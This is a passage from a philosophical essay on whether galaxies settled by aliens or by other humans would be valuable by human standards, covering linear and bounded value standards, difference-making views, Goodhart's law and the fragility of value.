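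This figure assumes that no one else, aliens included, would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. Suppose that humans stay in the Milky Way and aliens settle 84% of the other galaxies, which is Riché's estimate of how much other civilizations would recover. If an alien galaxy is worth a tenth of an ideal one, the affectable universe still achieves about 8% of its potential. Even if an alien galaxy were worth only a billionth of an ideal one, the aliens' galaxies together would be worth about 17 ideal Milky Ways. For someone with a linear standard, the value of a universe where humanity stays home could depend almost entirely on the aliens.

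The result also depends on which outcome we count as zero. If the aliens would settle the same galaxies whether humanity stayed home or died out, their achievements are part of both outcomes. They cancel out when we count extinction as zero, so the score measures what humanity adds. To measure how good the region is, we have to count an empty region as zero instead.

Using most of the galaxies wouldn't be enough for a mostly-great future either. Linear standards treat each parcel of resources separately, so some arrangement of matter must yield the most value per unit, and the ideal is to make as many copies of it as possible. This arrangement might be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or be a brief experience of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube. Forethought thinks the best arrangements are probably far better than almost all others, just as the richest people are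 far richer than most.

Some of the evidence for this comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought such ecstasy that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it, and Dostoevsky described the bliss of his epileptic seizures in similar terms. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade. In a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what distant civilizations will build, because it comes from people with very similar brains comparing their own memories. But Forethought points out that if we're merely unsure whether the best uses are far better than the rest, they are far better in expectation.

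This means that a galaxy full of happy, free aliens may still get a tiny score. So may a galaxy full of happy, free humans, unless they deliberately aim for the most valuable use of their resources.

Linear standards also favour extreme gambles. They rank a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system. The affectable universe contains about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, so if the best future is worth 1, even a perfect solar system is worth only about 10<sup>−22</sup>. The gamble is worth at least 0.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, almost 10<sup>17</sup> times as much. Most people would find this ranking absurd, which is one reason to think that value must have a ceiling.

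### What aliens do to a ceiling on value

If value is bounded, each addition counts for less as the total approaches a ceiling. This sounds easygoing, since a modest civilization might get most of the way to the ceiling on its own. Forethought replies that the universe is probably enormous and probably contains a vast number of alien civilizations. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, those civilizations have already brought the total much closer to it. Anything we add would then change the total by a comparatively small amount, and over such a small range value rises almost linearly.

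A simple function shows how this works. Let x be the total amount of good in the universe, measured in units of one common-sense utopia, and let its value be

B(x) = x/(x + 1).

The value can never exceed 1. Suppose humans could add at most 100 units. If A units of alien good already exist, adding h units of human good raises the value by B(A + h) − B(A). The table compares a universe without aliens to one with a million units of alien good.

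| Units humans add | Value added, no aliens | Share of the maximum humans could add | Value added, with aliens | Share of the maximum humans could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 50.5% | 1.0 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 91.8% | 1.0 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 10.0% |
| 50 | 0.980 | 99.0% | 5.0 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 50.0% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 100% | 1.0 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 100% |

A single common-sense utopia is already mostly-great if there are no aliens, but if there are, humans have to achieve about half of everything they could for their future to count as mostly-great. The presence of aliens therefore makes the standard for human futures fussy rather than easygoing, even though H's values are the same in both cases.

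Standards based on average welfare behave similarly. In *Population ethics and inaccessible* (2014), Carl Shulman considers p beings whom we can't affect and n new ones, whose welfare exceeds the existing average by w. Adding the new beings raises the average by wn/(n + p). While n is small compared with p, doubling n nearly doubles the gain, so the standard is practically linear. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) generalize this result in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They prove that when the unaffected population is large enough, both average views and views that give extra people diminishing value rank our options as if each new life counted for its welfare minus the average welfare of the unaffected population.

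Whether adding human lives is good therefore depends on how well off the aliens are. If a million aliens have an average welfare of 50, adding a hundred humans at 40 lowers the average, so each human counts as −10, even if they enjoy their lives. But if most aliens are miserable, even a barely tolerable human life raises the average.

Aliens could easily make up most of the unaffected population. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that a typical living planet produces 10<sup>23</sup> wild animals over its history, and that one in a million gives rise to a civilization that spreads between the stars and produces 10<sup>35</sup> individuals. Members of such civilizations would then outnumber wild animals by about a million to one. In a later version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) say that the beings we can't affect plausibly outnumber everyone who will ever live in the part of the universe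 we can affect. They don't estimate how happy the aliens are.

The argument seems to require near-certainty that the aliens exist, a weakness Shulman noticed in the case of averages. Suppose H thinks there's a 1% chance that humanity is alone. Adding one unit of good then has an expected value of at least 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and adding 100 units has one of about 0.0099. One unit still achieves about half of the maximum, because the crowded universe contributes almost nothing to either figure. So an easygoing standard remains easygoing unless H is almost sure that aliens exist in great numbers.

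This is a serious gap in the argument. Forethought calls it very likely that vast numbers of alien civilizations exist, but the argument needs more certainty than that. The gap matters less for averaging views, because the animals that have already lived on Earth provide a large unaffected population whether or not there are aliens. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out.

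Even if H is sure about the aliens, the table shows that little is at stake for this part of H's values, because everything humans could do would add only 10<sup>−10</sup> of the possible value. As Shulman points out, someone in this position might attend to other concerns instead, such as friendship, virtue or a chocolate bar, so H may rarely act on these fussy values about the cosmos.

Some philosophers think that distant beings shouldn't affect our choices in this way. Shulman quotes a case from Nick Beckstead in which world leaders plan to build a system for deflecting asteroids. They then learn that people in an unreachable region planted life on Earth, and that a great many of these people once lived excellent lives. The leaders decide that saving humanity is now much less important, since the universe already contains so much value. Beckstead finds this unreasonable. Anyone who agrees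 has a reason to reject a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, and can either return to a linear standard or leave the aliens out of the total.

### Valuing only the difference humanity makes

A difference-making view values only the difference humanity makes and ignores how much good exists elsewhere. Humanity then starts at the bottom of the curve however many aliens there are, so one common-sense utopia can be mostly-great again. But the ceiling has to be low enough for humans to get near it, or the view is practically linear too.

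Ignoring the aliens has a price. Suppose that a coin toss has determined whether aliens elsewhere produce 0 units of good or 10, and that humanity must choose a plan without knowing the result:

| | Humans add if aliens produce 0 | Humans add if aliens produce 10 | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4 | 4 | 4 or 14 |
| Plan B | 15 | −5 | 15 or 5 |

Plan B gives a 50% chance of 15 and a 50% chance of 5, while plan A gives a 50% chance of 14 and a 50% chance of 4. Plan B is at least as likely as plan A to reach any given total. But suppose H applies the curve B(x) only to humanity's contribution, and its mirror image to losses. Plan A then scores 0.8 and plan B only about 0.05, so H chooses the plan that gives the universe worse prospects. Forethought considers this kind of result (a violation of "stochastic dominance") a major problem for difference-making views.

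Tarsney and Thomas discuss a related proposal to count only what lies in our causal future. One of their objections is that people who share this standard can work against each other. Suppose Ann and Bob each want the highest average welfare among the people in their own future. Ann acts first, creating either one person with welfare 0, who will be gone before Bob acts, or one person with welfare −1, who will live later. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that person and creates the one at 6, so the average from Ann's point of view is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob has to count that person and does better to create the three at 5, for an average of 3.5. So Ann creates the unhappy person, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

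Difference-making has a simpler drawback in the case of the settled galaxy. On this view, H can be easygoing about human futures only because nothing aliens do counts, so the view gives H no reason to be glad that the aliens are flourishing.

H could try to repair this by giving each civilization its own curve and adding the results. A modest alien civilization would then be worth nearly as much as a splendid one, and its value wouldn't depend on how many others there were. But H would have to decide what counts as one civilization. If a civilization with 10 units of good has a value of 10/11, or about 0.91, the same people divided into two civilizations of 5 units each have a total value of about 1.67. It's hard to believe that the division alone could add so much value.

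Kalle Grill's view applies a similar idea to generations, adding up the average welfare of each one. This is partly to avoid the "Egyptology objection", that the value of having a child today shouldn't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that this escapes only the most literal version of the objection, because the value of adding a life still depends on other people who seem irrelevant. The same reply applies to a curve for each civilization, because the value of a new alien life would depend on how much good the rest of its civilization had already produced.

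### One bad star in 10<sup>22</sup>

A difference-making view with a low ceiling can still be fussy, depending on how it combines goods with bads. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of each would cancel out on a linear view. H can count them separately, by applying the curve to each and then subtracting, which gives B(g) − B(b), or jointly, by subtracting first and applying the curve to the difference, which gives B(g − b).

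Suppose that humanity settles all 10<sup>22</sup> stars of the affectable universe and that everything goes perfectly, except that one star's worth of resources goes to something as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. If we count goods and bads separately, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads subtract 0.5. The total is just under 0.5, so the future isn't mostly-great. The flaw takes up one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of the resources. The same fraction of the world's current wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. Few civilizations, human or alien, could keep cruelty and accidents to so small a share of their resources.

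With joint counting, the bad star hardly matters, because g − b is still about 10<sup>22</sup>. But joint counting leads to what Forethought calls "scale-tipping". If a million galaxies of horrors exactly cancel a million galaxies of flourishing, the future is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the value of the whole future to 0.5. It seems strange that one solar system could make that much difference to a future that contains a million galaxies of horrors.

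If there is a limit to how bad a future can be, then near that limit H should accept an almost unlimited amount of further suffering for a small amount of good (with separate counting) or for an even chance of enough good to compensate (with joint counting). If there is no limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, and H may have to welcome human extinction. According to Forethought, extinction would no longer be the safe choice if aliens would probably settle our part of the universe after we were gone and were even more likely than us to fill it with suffering.

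Forethought concludes that most plausible standards are fussy. Of the views it considers, only a difference-making view with a low ceiling and joint counting is probably easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that view implausible.

### Being unsure which standard is right

Someone who is unsure which standard is right could average them, but the result depends on how much each standard is assumed to have at stake. Suppose that H gives equal credence to three standards, two of which value common-sense utopia at 0.8 and one at 0.0001. If all three have the same amount at stake between extinction and the best feasible future, the average is 0.53, just above the threshold for mostly-great. Forethought considers this assumption arbitrary, because the size of the best feasible future depends on the size of the affectable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was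 over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone who averaged in this way would have had to cut the weight of the linear standard by a factor of a billion in response.

If the fussy standard instead has a thousand times as much at stake as each of the others, common-sense utopia is worth

(0.8 + 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.0001)/(1 + 1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.002,

and H is fussy again. Forethought thinks that the most plausible methods of comparison do give unbounded standards more weight when we choose among good futures, but it doesn't put much confidence in any particular method.

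### Objections and replies

The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that the product model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, since no product of numbers between 0 and 1 is negative. Humanity might, for example, spread suffering wildlife through space or mistreat digital minds. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill set negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, and don't regard them as very unlikely. This is reasonable in an essay about improving good futures, but it means the model can't show how to value an alien galaxy that may contain more misery than joy.

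The same blog post points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best, so avoiding extinction would be far less important than improving the futures in which humanity survives. Another reader drew nearly the opposite lesson, that there is more to gain in worlds where value is robust, because if value is that fragile, any improvement we make will still leave many factors wrong. MacAskill replied that this is right if there are 100 factors but perhaps not if there are five. Nobody has a principled way of counting the factors, so the figure of 0.03 is best taken as an illustration.

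A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought notes in the sequel that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. This is more reassuring about humans than about aliens. Aliens will presumably be good at hitting their own targets, but that helps by human standards only if their targets overlap with ours.

Moorhouse worries about a "missing mood", in which people picture a future as barren because it is worth only 0.00001 of the best feasible one. He reminds readers in the discussion thread that such a future might be wildly better than today's world, and that all its joy, freedom and discovery would be real. The same is true of an alien galaxy with a tiny score. The score measures how the galaxy compares with an ideal one, so a fussy person can consistently be delighted that it exists.

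One participant in the thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but doubted that we should aim at them, since we'll probably miss. He preferred to keep improving society from wherever it is. Moorhouse replied that the essays don't recommend staking everything on a slim chance of the best future, and that he hopes the two approaches will mostly favour the same actions.

### Is an anti-realist free to be easygoing?

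In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill report that their intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken. An anti-realist may question whether such intuitions can be mistaken. If no fact makes fussiness correct, perhaps H can decide that common-sense utopia is good enough.

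MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the introduction to the series, says that the argument doesn't depend on moral realism, though he grants that sympathy for realism or anti-realism might affect how easy someone thinks eutopia is to achieve. An anti-realist can replace "the correct moral view" with their own reflective values. The claim that "most plausible standards are fussy" then becomes a prediction about what people would want after reflection, and H's intuition would be mistaken if H would give it up after thinking things through.

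This limits H's freedom. H can't get rid of a fussy preference by pointing out that no fact supports it, because no fact supports an easygoing one either. Someone who cares about each happy life as much as the last, however many there are, has a linear standard even if they find it inconvenient. They could try to train themselves out of it, but by their present values that would be a bad idea, since they might then settle for a future that lacks nearly everything they now care about.

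But reflection often shows people that their preferences conflict. H may find that all of the following are appealing:

- common-sense utopia is nearly as good as anything could be;
- another happy galaxy is always as good as the one before;
- what matters is the universe as a whole.

H can't consistently hold both of the first two. The first and third are compatible if humanity is alone but conflict in a universe full of aliens. A realist would ask which of the three is false, while an anti-realist has to ask which one they would be least sorry to give up. Moorhouse and MacAskill would mostly keep the second and third. Someone else might keep the first and accept the drawbacks, including plan A in the coin-toss case. That choice looks irrational to a person who cares about the universe's total value, but not necessarily to one who mainly cares about what humanity does. So several of the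 essay's arguments against easygoing standards have less force for an anti-realist, because they show the drawbacks of such a standard without showing that it's false.

We have little evidence about where people would end up. MacAskill has said that his own reflective preferences are more likely to be cosmic in scale if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge in their values, and closer to common sense if they wouldn't. On that account, anti-realists who expect little convergence have some reason to expect to be easygoing. But a reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* who considered moral realism "sort of false" still thought the best future might be a universe packed with computers simulating minds, each living in its own fantasy world.

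How easygoing H should be about kind is still an open question, and it matters more for aliens. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values. Someone with this view might be content with one solar system and still see no value in a million alien galaxies. A person with a linear standard who cares only about happiness could always want more galaxies but not care which species enjoys them.

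## Whether the case against alien values also counts against other humans

Anyone who thinks a great future must have recognisably human values has to say how closely its values must match ours. In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shaped it had inherited human morality reliably and in detail. People usually cite this as a reason to fear AI, and it is also part of why Soares ranks alien control so far below human control. But humans don't all have exactly the same values. If small differences are enough to ruin a galaxy, a galaxy run by other people may be worth little more than one run by aliens.

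### Losing one ingredient

Yudkowsky had nothing against strange futures, but he didn't expect a good one to arise by itself, because he thought that several ingredients of human value are each indispensable. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), goes through his examples:

- A mind that never gets bored might find one excellent experience and replay it forever.
- A mind that doesn't care about contact with reality might spend eternity feeling that it had made discoveries and helped friends, without doing either.
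- A mind that doesn't care about consciousness might make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

In Forethought's product model, each of these futures would be worth nothing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a formal version by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They treat human value as a set of attributes and find conditions under which optimizing for any measure that omits one attribute is catastrophic.

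Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, which Carlsmith quotes. If random errors were gradually added to an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, Yudkowsky expects that the value of what an AI built from it would fall rapidly, even with nothing as large as consciousness missing. Unlike the weaker claim, this one could also count against other humans' values, since most people care about consciousness but few would write the same 1,000 bytes.

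He was less strict about which aliens humans might like. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of his essays, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of things whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He thought we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just the few things on the list. Evolution could plausibly produce all three. Pleasure and pain are a simple way to get an animal to learn, and animals that have to keep learning, such as parrots and dogs, seem to suffer when they have nothing to do. But wanting to be friends with a species requires much less than wanting it to decide what happens to a galaxy.

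### Why similar values might come apart

The theoretical case for fragility comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes you into cases that behave very differently, where the correlation no longer holds.

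We can treat an alien's values as an imperfect measure of H's. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example about an AI system's outputs, and we can apply the same numbers to three ways of arranging a planet. The alien's score is 60% H's score and 40% something H doesn't care about.

| Arrangement | How common it is without optimization | H's score | The other thing | Alien's score |
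|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| City | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Lattice | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across planets as they normally occur, the two scores are positively correlated. A weak civilization that can build only gardens and cities will choose gardens, which H also prefers. A more powerful one that can build anything will choose the lattice everywhere, and H's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, below the 0.74 it would average if nobody optimized. People who train AI systems call this overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where raising the score on the measure lowers the score on the true goal.

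In this example H still gets 0.4, which is far from nothing. The argument for fragility needs something more drastic. As Carlsmith states it, a powerful agent searches such a large space of possibilities that the correlation breaks down completely. Learning that a galaxy is the best possible one by the alien's standard then tells H nothing about its value, so H should expect it to be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter. Most people would find that close to worthless. (Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be quite content, because random matter doesn't suffer.)

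Imperfect correlation alone doesn't produce this result. Suppose H and the alien each score a million options, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9 throughout the range. On average, the alien's favourite will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean by the alien's scores and about 4.4 by H's. H's own favourite would average about 4.9 by H's scores, so if the alien chooses, H loses only about a tenth of the possible gain over an average option.

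Much more can go wrong if the two standards occasionally disagree enormously. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends critically on how common extreme discrepancies between the goal and the measure are. When the discrepancy has a long tail, meaning that extreme values are relatively common, optimizing the measure can do active harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that strong optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, and becomes useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail gets heavier.

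This does not necessarily help anyone who agrees with Forethought that a few uses of resources are far better than the rest. Their standard has a heavy tail, but if the alien's standard has an equally heavy tail and ranks different things highest, the discrepancy between the two has a heavy tail too. The mathematics therefore leaves open whether the two species would pick similar things when they can have anything they want.

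*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximizes an imperfect measure of the true goal. In the model, a sufficiently capable agent will make things worse than they are today, unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the measure. A less capable agent can improve on the present with the same sort of measure. The theorem depends on how much information about the true goal the measure contains, not on who holds the measure, so it applies to humans as well as aliens. Two humans share far more of this information than a human and an alien do, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they share enough.

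### Grace's missing nose

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that Yudkowsky's examples don't support his conclusion, because each sets a whole component of human value to zero, which tells us little about smaller changes. You could equally say that human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet a program that has learned from many photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom.

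Grace also doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. If an agent had a slightly different concept of justice, or cared a little too much about satisfaction relative to joy, it isn't obvious that applying its values across the cosmos would be a moral disaster.

This is a good reply to the examples, but it helps the case for other humans' values more than the case for aliens'. Grace was writing about AI systems that learn from human examples, and humans also learn their values partly from one another. Aliens haven't learned from us, so they could easily be missing the equivalent of a nose. They could also value something we don't, like the unknown quantity that made the lattice attractive.

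Grace also points out that different people would probably have somewhat different values however long they reflected, so "human values" is a region rather than a single point. Even one person could end up in different parts of the region, depending on arbitrary features of how they reflected. Grace argues that if an AI's values fell inside the region, you should expect it to do no worse than if other humans determined the future, though this might still be a huge loss compared with deciding the future yourself. By the same reasoning, an alien species whose values fell inside the human region would be no worse, by H's standard, than H's fellow humans.

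### The deeper atheism

Carlsmith asks how Yudkowsky's argument from extremal Goodhart can single out nonhumans. The argument sets no minimum for how much two sets of values must differ before it applies, so Carlsmith wonders how many humans' values it rules out along with nonhuman ones.

Some of his friends would be happy with a future of optimal experiences, either repeated endlessly or enjoyed inside machines that simulate a life. Yudkowsky gives both as examples of how to lose all value. If the friends still felt this way after reflection, then by his standard they would be as bad as paperclip maximizers, despite having ordinary human brains. Classical and negative utilitarians also often think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering, would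 prefer to leave it empty.

Carlsmith credits Carl Shulman with an example in which two people's values are even closer. Two hedonists agree that only pleasure matters and that the best future contains as much of it as possible, but they differ slightly about what perfect pleasure is. One wants to fill the galaxies with hedonium-1, matter arranged to produce the best experience according to her conception, and the other wants hedonium-2. On Earth, they agree about everything for practical purposes. But if the value of slightly mutated happiness drops off as quickly as Yudkowsky thinks, each hedonist should regard the other's galaxy as nearly worthless.

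The hedonists could reply that hedonium-2 is still very pleasant, and that a small difference in the recipe makes only a small difference in value. This seems quite plausible, but if it's true, Yudkowsky's stronger claim is false, and an alien's conception of pleasure might also be close enough.

Humans also want things for themselves and their families. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants the same things for Sally, their goals conflict even though their psychologies are very similar. Aliens don't make this kind of conflict any worse.

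The argument even applies to a single person over time. Reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion might permanently change your values, if only slightly. Carlsmith takes this to the absurd conclusion that you can trust nobody with the future except yourself at this moment. He calls this a "yet-deeper atheism", because it extends Yudkowsky's distrust of God and machines to everyone else. He doesn't accept it himself, and thinks that a great many humans, if they controlled the future, would make it much better than one full of paperclips.

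Most people don't accept it either, because they, like H, expect to change and don't regard every change as a catastrophe. If H would be content with any of several sets of values that reflection might lead to, H should also accept differences as large as those between them in other humans and in aliens. H could answer that a later self is acceptable because it developed from H, not because of what it would build. But that is attachment to a lineage, like Cohen's, and doesn't make the galaxies that others shape any worse.

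A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that if adding people who don't share your values were bad for you, ordinary population growth would be too. The reader doubts that an Earth of 800 million people would be better for any of us than one of 8 billion. This shows that people with different values can make good neighbours. Carlsmith would agree, since he thinks much of the fear comes from imagining that a single agent controls everything. Humans have mostly not had to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power, but nobody from Earth would be there to restrain aliens who reached a galaxy first.

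### Free choices in reflection

Reflection might make people's values converge even if they differ now. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that a subjectivist shouldn't count on this.

Forethought considers two people who already agree about a great deal because both became classical utilitarians after reflection. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and kinds of brain produce those experiences most efficiently. Computers might support a vast range of experiences that nobody has ever had. For a realist, some fact about these experiences might settle which is best, but an anti-realist has only human preferences to go on, and these developed for a tiny part of the range. Forethought compares the two people agreeing to their picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

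One reply is that everyone could agree to aim for whatever mental states are most attractive to the minds that have them. But people already value some experiences they don't find attractive in this sense, including sad films and hard exercise. Derek Parfit, whom Forethought quotes, saw no distinctive quality shared by quenching a great thirst, solving a problem and knowing that your child is happy.

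People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle. They need a theory of welfare, a list of other things that matter, a rate at which to trade them off, and an exact formula for any diminishing returns. Forethought calls such open questions "free parameters".

You also have to choose a method of reflection, which means deciding how to resolve conflicts among your preferences, how to weigh intuitions against the simplicity of a theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far you are willing to move from the views you started with. If there were an objectively correct method, everyone could use it. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything in ethics is objectively correct, and they have no obvious reason to make an exception for the method of reflection.

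The essay compares people who agree now to two walkers who set off from the same spot. After ten metres they must still be close together, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. In the simplest mathematical model, each person's view moves at random in a plane, and the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time.

Suppose this model has two humans who start at the same point and an alien who starts 100 units away. If each coordinate of each view changes with a variance of 1 per step, the typical (root-mean-square) distance after t steps is √(4t) between the two humans and √(10,000 + 4t) between either human and the alien.

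| Steps of reflection | Human to human | Human to alien |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 102 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 224 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,002 |

After enough undirected reflection, the humans end up almost as far from each other as from the alien, so the alien's different starting point hardly matters. Reflection isn't really a random walk, because people discard beliefs when they find errors in them and may reject an argument that leads to a horrible conclusion. But anyone who claims that humans would stay close together has to suppose that something pulls them toward similar values, and then has to say whether it would pull aliens there too.

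### Who would converge with whom?

If we treat realism and anti-realism as predictions about convergence, a middle position is that beings agree only if they start close together, as humans do. Forethought describes three possibilities. The table adds what each would mean for H, assuming H has a fussy standard and ends up with the shared view wherever there is one.

| Who converges after reflection | Galaxies run by other humans | Galaxies run by aliens |
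|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Mostly poor | Mostly poor |
| Humans with each other, but not with aliens or AIs | Often excellent | Mostly poor |
| A fair share of humans, aliens and AIs | Often excellent | Often excellent |

Only the middle row gives H a strong reason to prefer human control. This view is common, but Forethought thinks it is less plausible than the other two. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too weak to bring everyone to it. Something about the world itself would have to do that, such as arguments that are much stronger for one view than for others, or good experiences that lead whoever has them to believe they are good. These would probably affect aliens too. There is also nothing special about the species boundary in the middle row. Replacing "humans" with "people of my religion" or "people quite like me" gives another hypothesis of the same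 type.

The top row gives an ugly argument for seeking personal power. If nobody else will converge with you, the future will be good by your standard only to the extent that you control it. Forethought doesn't recommend seeking power. Suppose the top row is true and a power-seeker increased their influence a hundredfold, raising the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what they could have achieved with total control. Nearly all the value would still be out of reach. Forethought expects ordinary efforts to make the future go well to accomplish more if the bottom row is true, and advises acting mostly on that assumption. This advice concerns where effort does the most good and isn't evidence that aliens will agree with us.

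### Keeping a line between humans and aliens

Someone who still thinks human control is far better than alien control could point out that humans have more in common with each other than with aliens, including similar bodies, genes and emotions and a good deal of culture. Nobody in this debate denies that, but the argument works only if humans have enough in common to value a future controlled by other humans, and too little in common with aliens to value one controlled by them.

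To illustrate, suppose that an ideal galaxy is worth 1 to H and that a galaxy run according to values at distance d from H's is worth e<sup>−d/s</sup>, where a larger s means that H tolerates more difference. Let other humans' values be at distance 1 and aliens' values at distance 10.

| Tolerance (s) | Another human's galaxy | An alien's galaxy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | practically 0 | 0.00005 |
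| 3 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

If value is extremely fragile, H loses nearly everything either way, and if it's robust, both galaxies are good, so H has a lot to gain from human control only if value is moderately fragile. Soares gives humans a far better chance than aliens of reaching a utopia, which makes sense on this middle view. The view could be right, but it requires giving up the claim that any small difference in values ruins the future. We also don't know how to measure distance between values, and some humans may be further from H than some aliens are. For example, a kind alien with odd tastes might well do better than Stalin by H's standard.

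Others hope that **values saturate**. Much of the conflict between Bob and Sally concerns things they want for themselves, and a person can use only so much food, comfort and status. Forethought gives a simple model, U = f(x) + y, where x is spending on yourself, y is spending on others, and f rises more and more slowly. If f(x) is 100 × ln x, you stop spending on yourself at 100 units, because the next unit adds more to U if you give it away. Someone with 1,000 units would give away 90%, and someone with a billion would give away nearly all of it. Once everyone is rich enough, the impartial concern that people share might be all that remains.

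But selfish desires may have no limit. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies, or want a larger galactic art installation than a rival's. The current giving of the world's billionaires isn't encouraging either. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. People would also have to share the desires that remain after their selfish ones are satisfied, and the example of the two hedonists shows how unselfish people can still disagree.

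Saturation also does little to distinguish humans from aliens, since an evolved alien presumably has needs that a planet or two could satisfy. Carlsmith likewise suggests that if saturation solves the problem between humans, we might be able to build AIs whose values saturate too.

Finally, **human disagreements might shrink with reflection**. Many moral disputes are partly factual. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information would resolve their disagreement. Most people also already want health, wealth and freedom for everyone. Forethought replies that these are means to almost any end, so we should expect this agreement to break down once everyone has plenty and people turn to what they value for its own sake. Aliens would want health and wealth for the same reason, so agreeing on them hardly distinguishes humans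 from aliens.

Some agreement may also result from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A civilization in control of its own galaxy would face no such pressure from outsiders.

Carlsmith calls strong convergence among humans a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. One could defend it by finding something that would cause humans to converge. A cause in human psychology would preserve the distinction between humans and aliens, but it would have to be powerful enough to settle all the free parameters. If the cause lay in the arguments themselves, or in what experience is like, aliens might converge on the same view.

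Some readers who commented on Forethought's argument expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, so they wouldn't mind if others reached different views. Forethought thinks this may be like a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever, since both people will have changed enormously. The suggestion is more promising than that comparison implies, because you can want someone to get what they want without resembling them, as Christiano's example of the weaker species showed. But if H cares about strangers in this way however much they have changed, it's hard to see why H wouldn't care about aliens too.

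### What evidence would help

Whether the case against alien values also applies to other humans depends on two claims that need separate testing, since either could be true without the other. The first is that value is fragile, meaning that a small difference in values leads to a large loss under strong optimization. The second is that people's values would still differ after reflection. Fragility would do no harm among humans if everyone's values converged exactly, and if value is robust, people could disagree forever and still admire what others did with their galaxies.

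To test how fragile value is, we could ask people with well-developed but different views to describe their ideal futures in detail, then have each person rate the others' futures using the gamble method. If utilitarians who disagree only slightly about pleasure gave each other's futures scores near zero, that would support Yudkowsky's stronger claim. Scores above a half would suggest that tolerance is fairly high. The ratings would be rough because people are bad at imagining such futures, but we currently have little other evidence beyond a handful of thought experiments.

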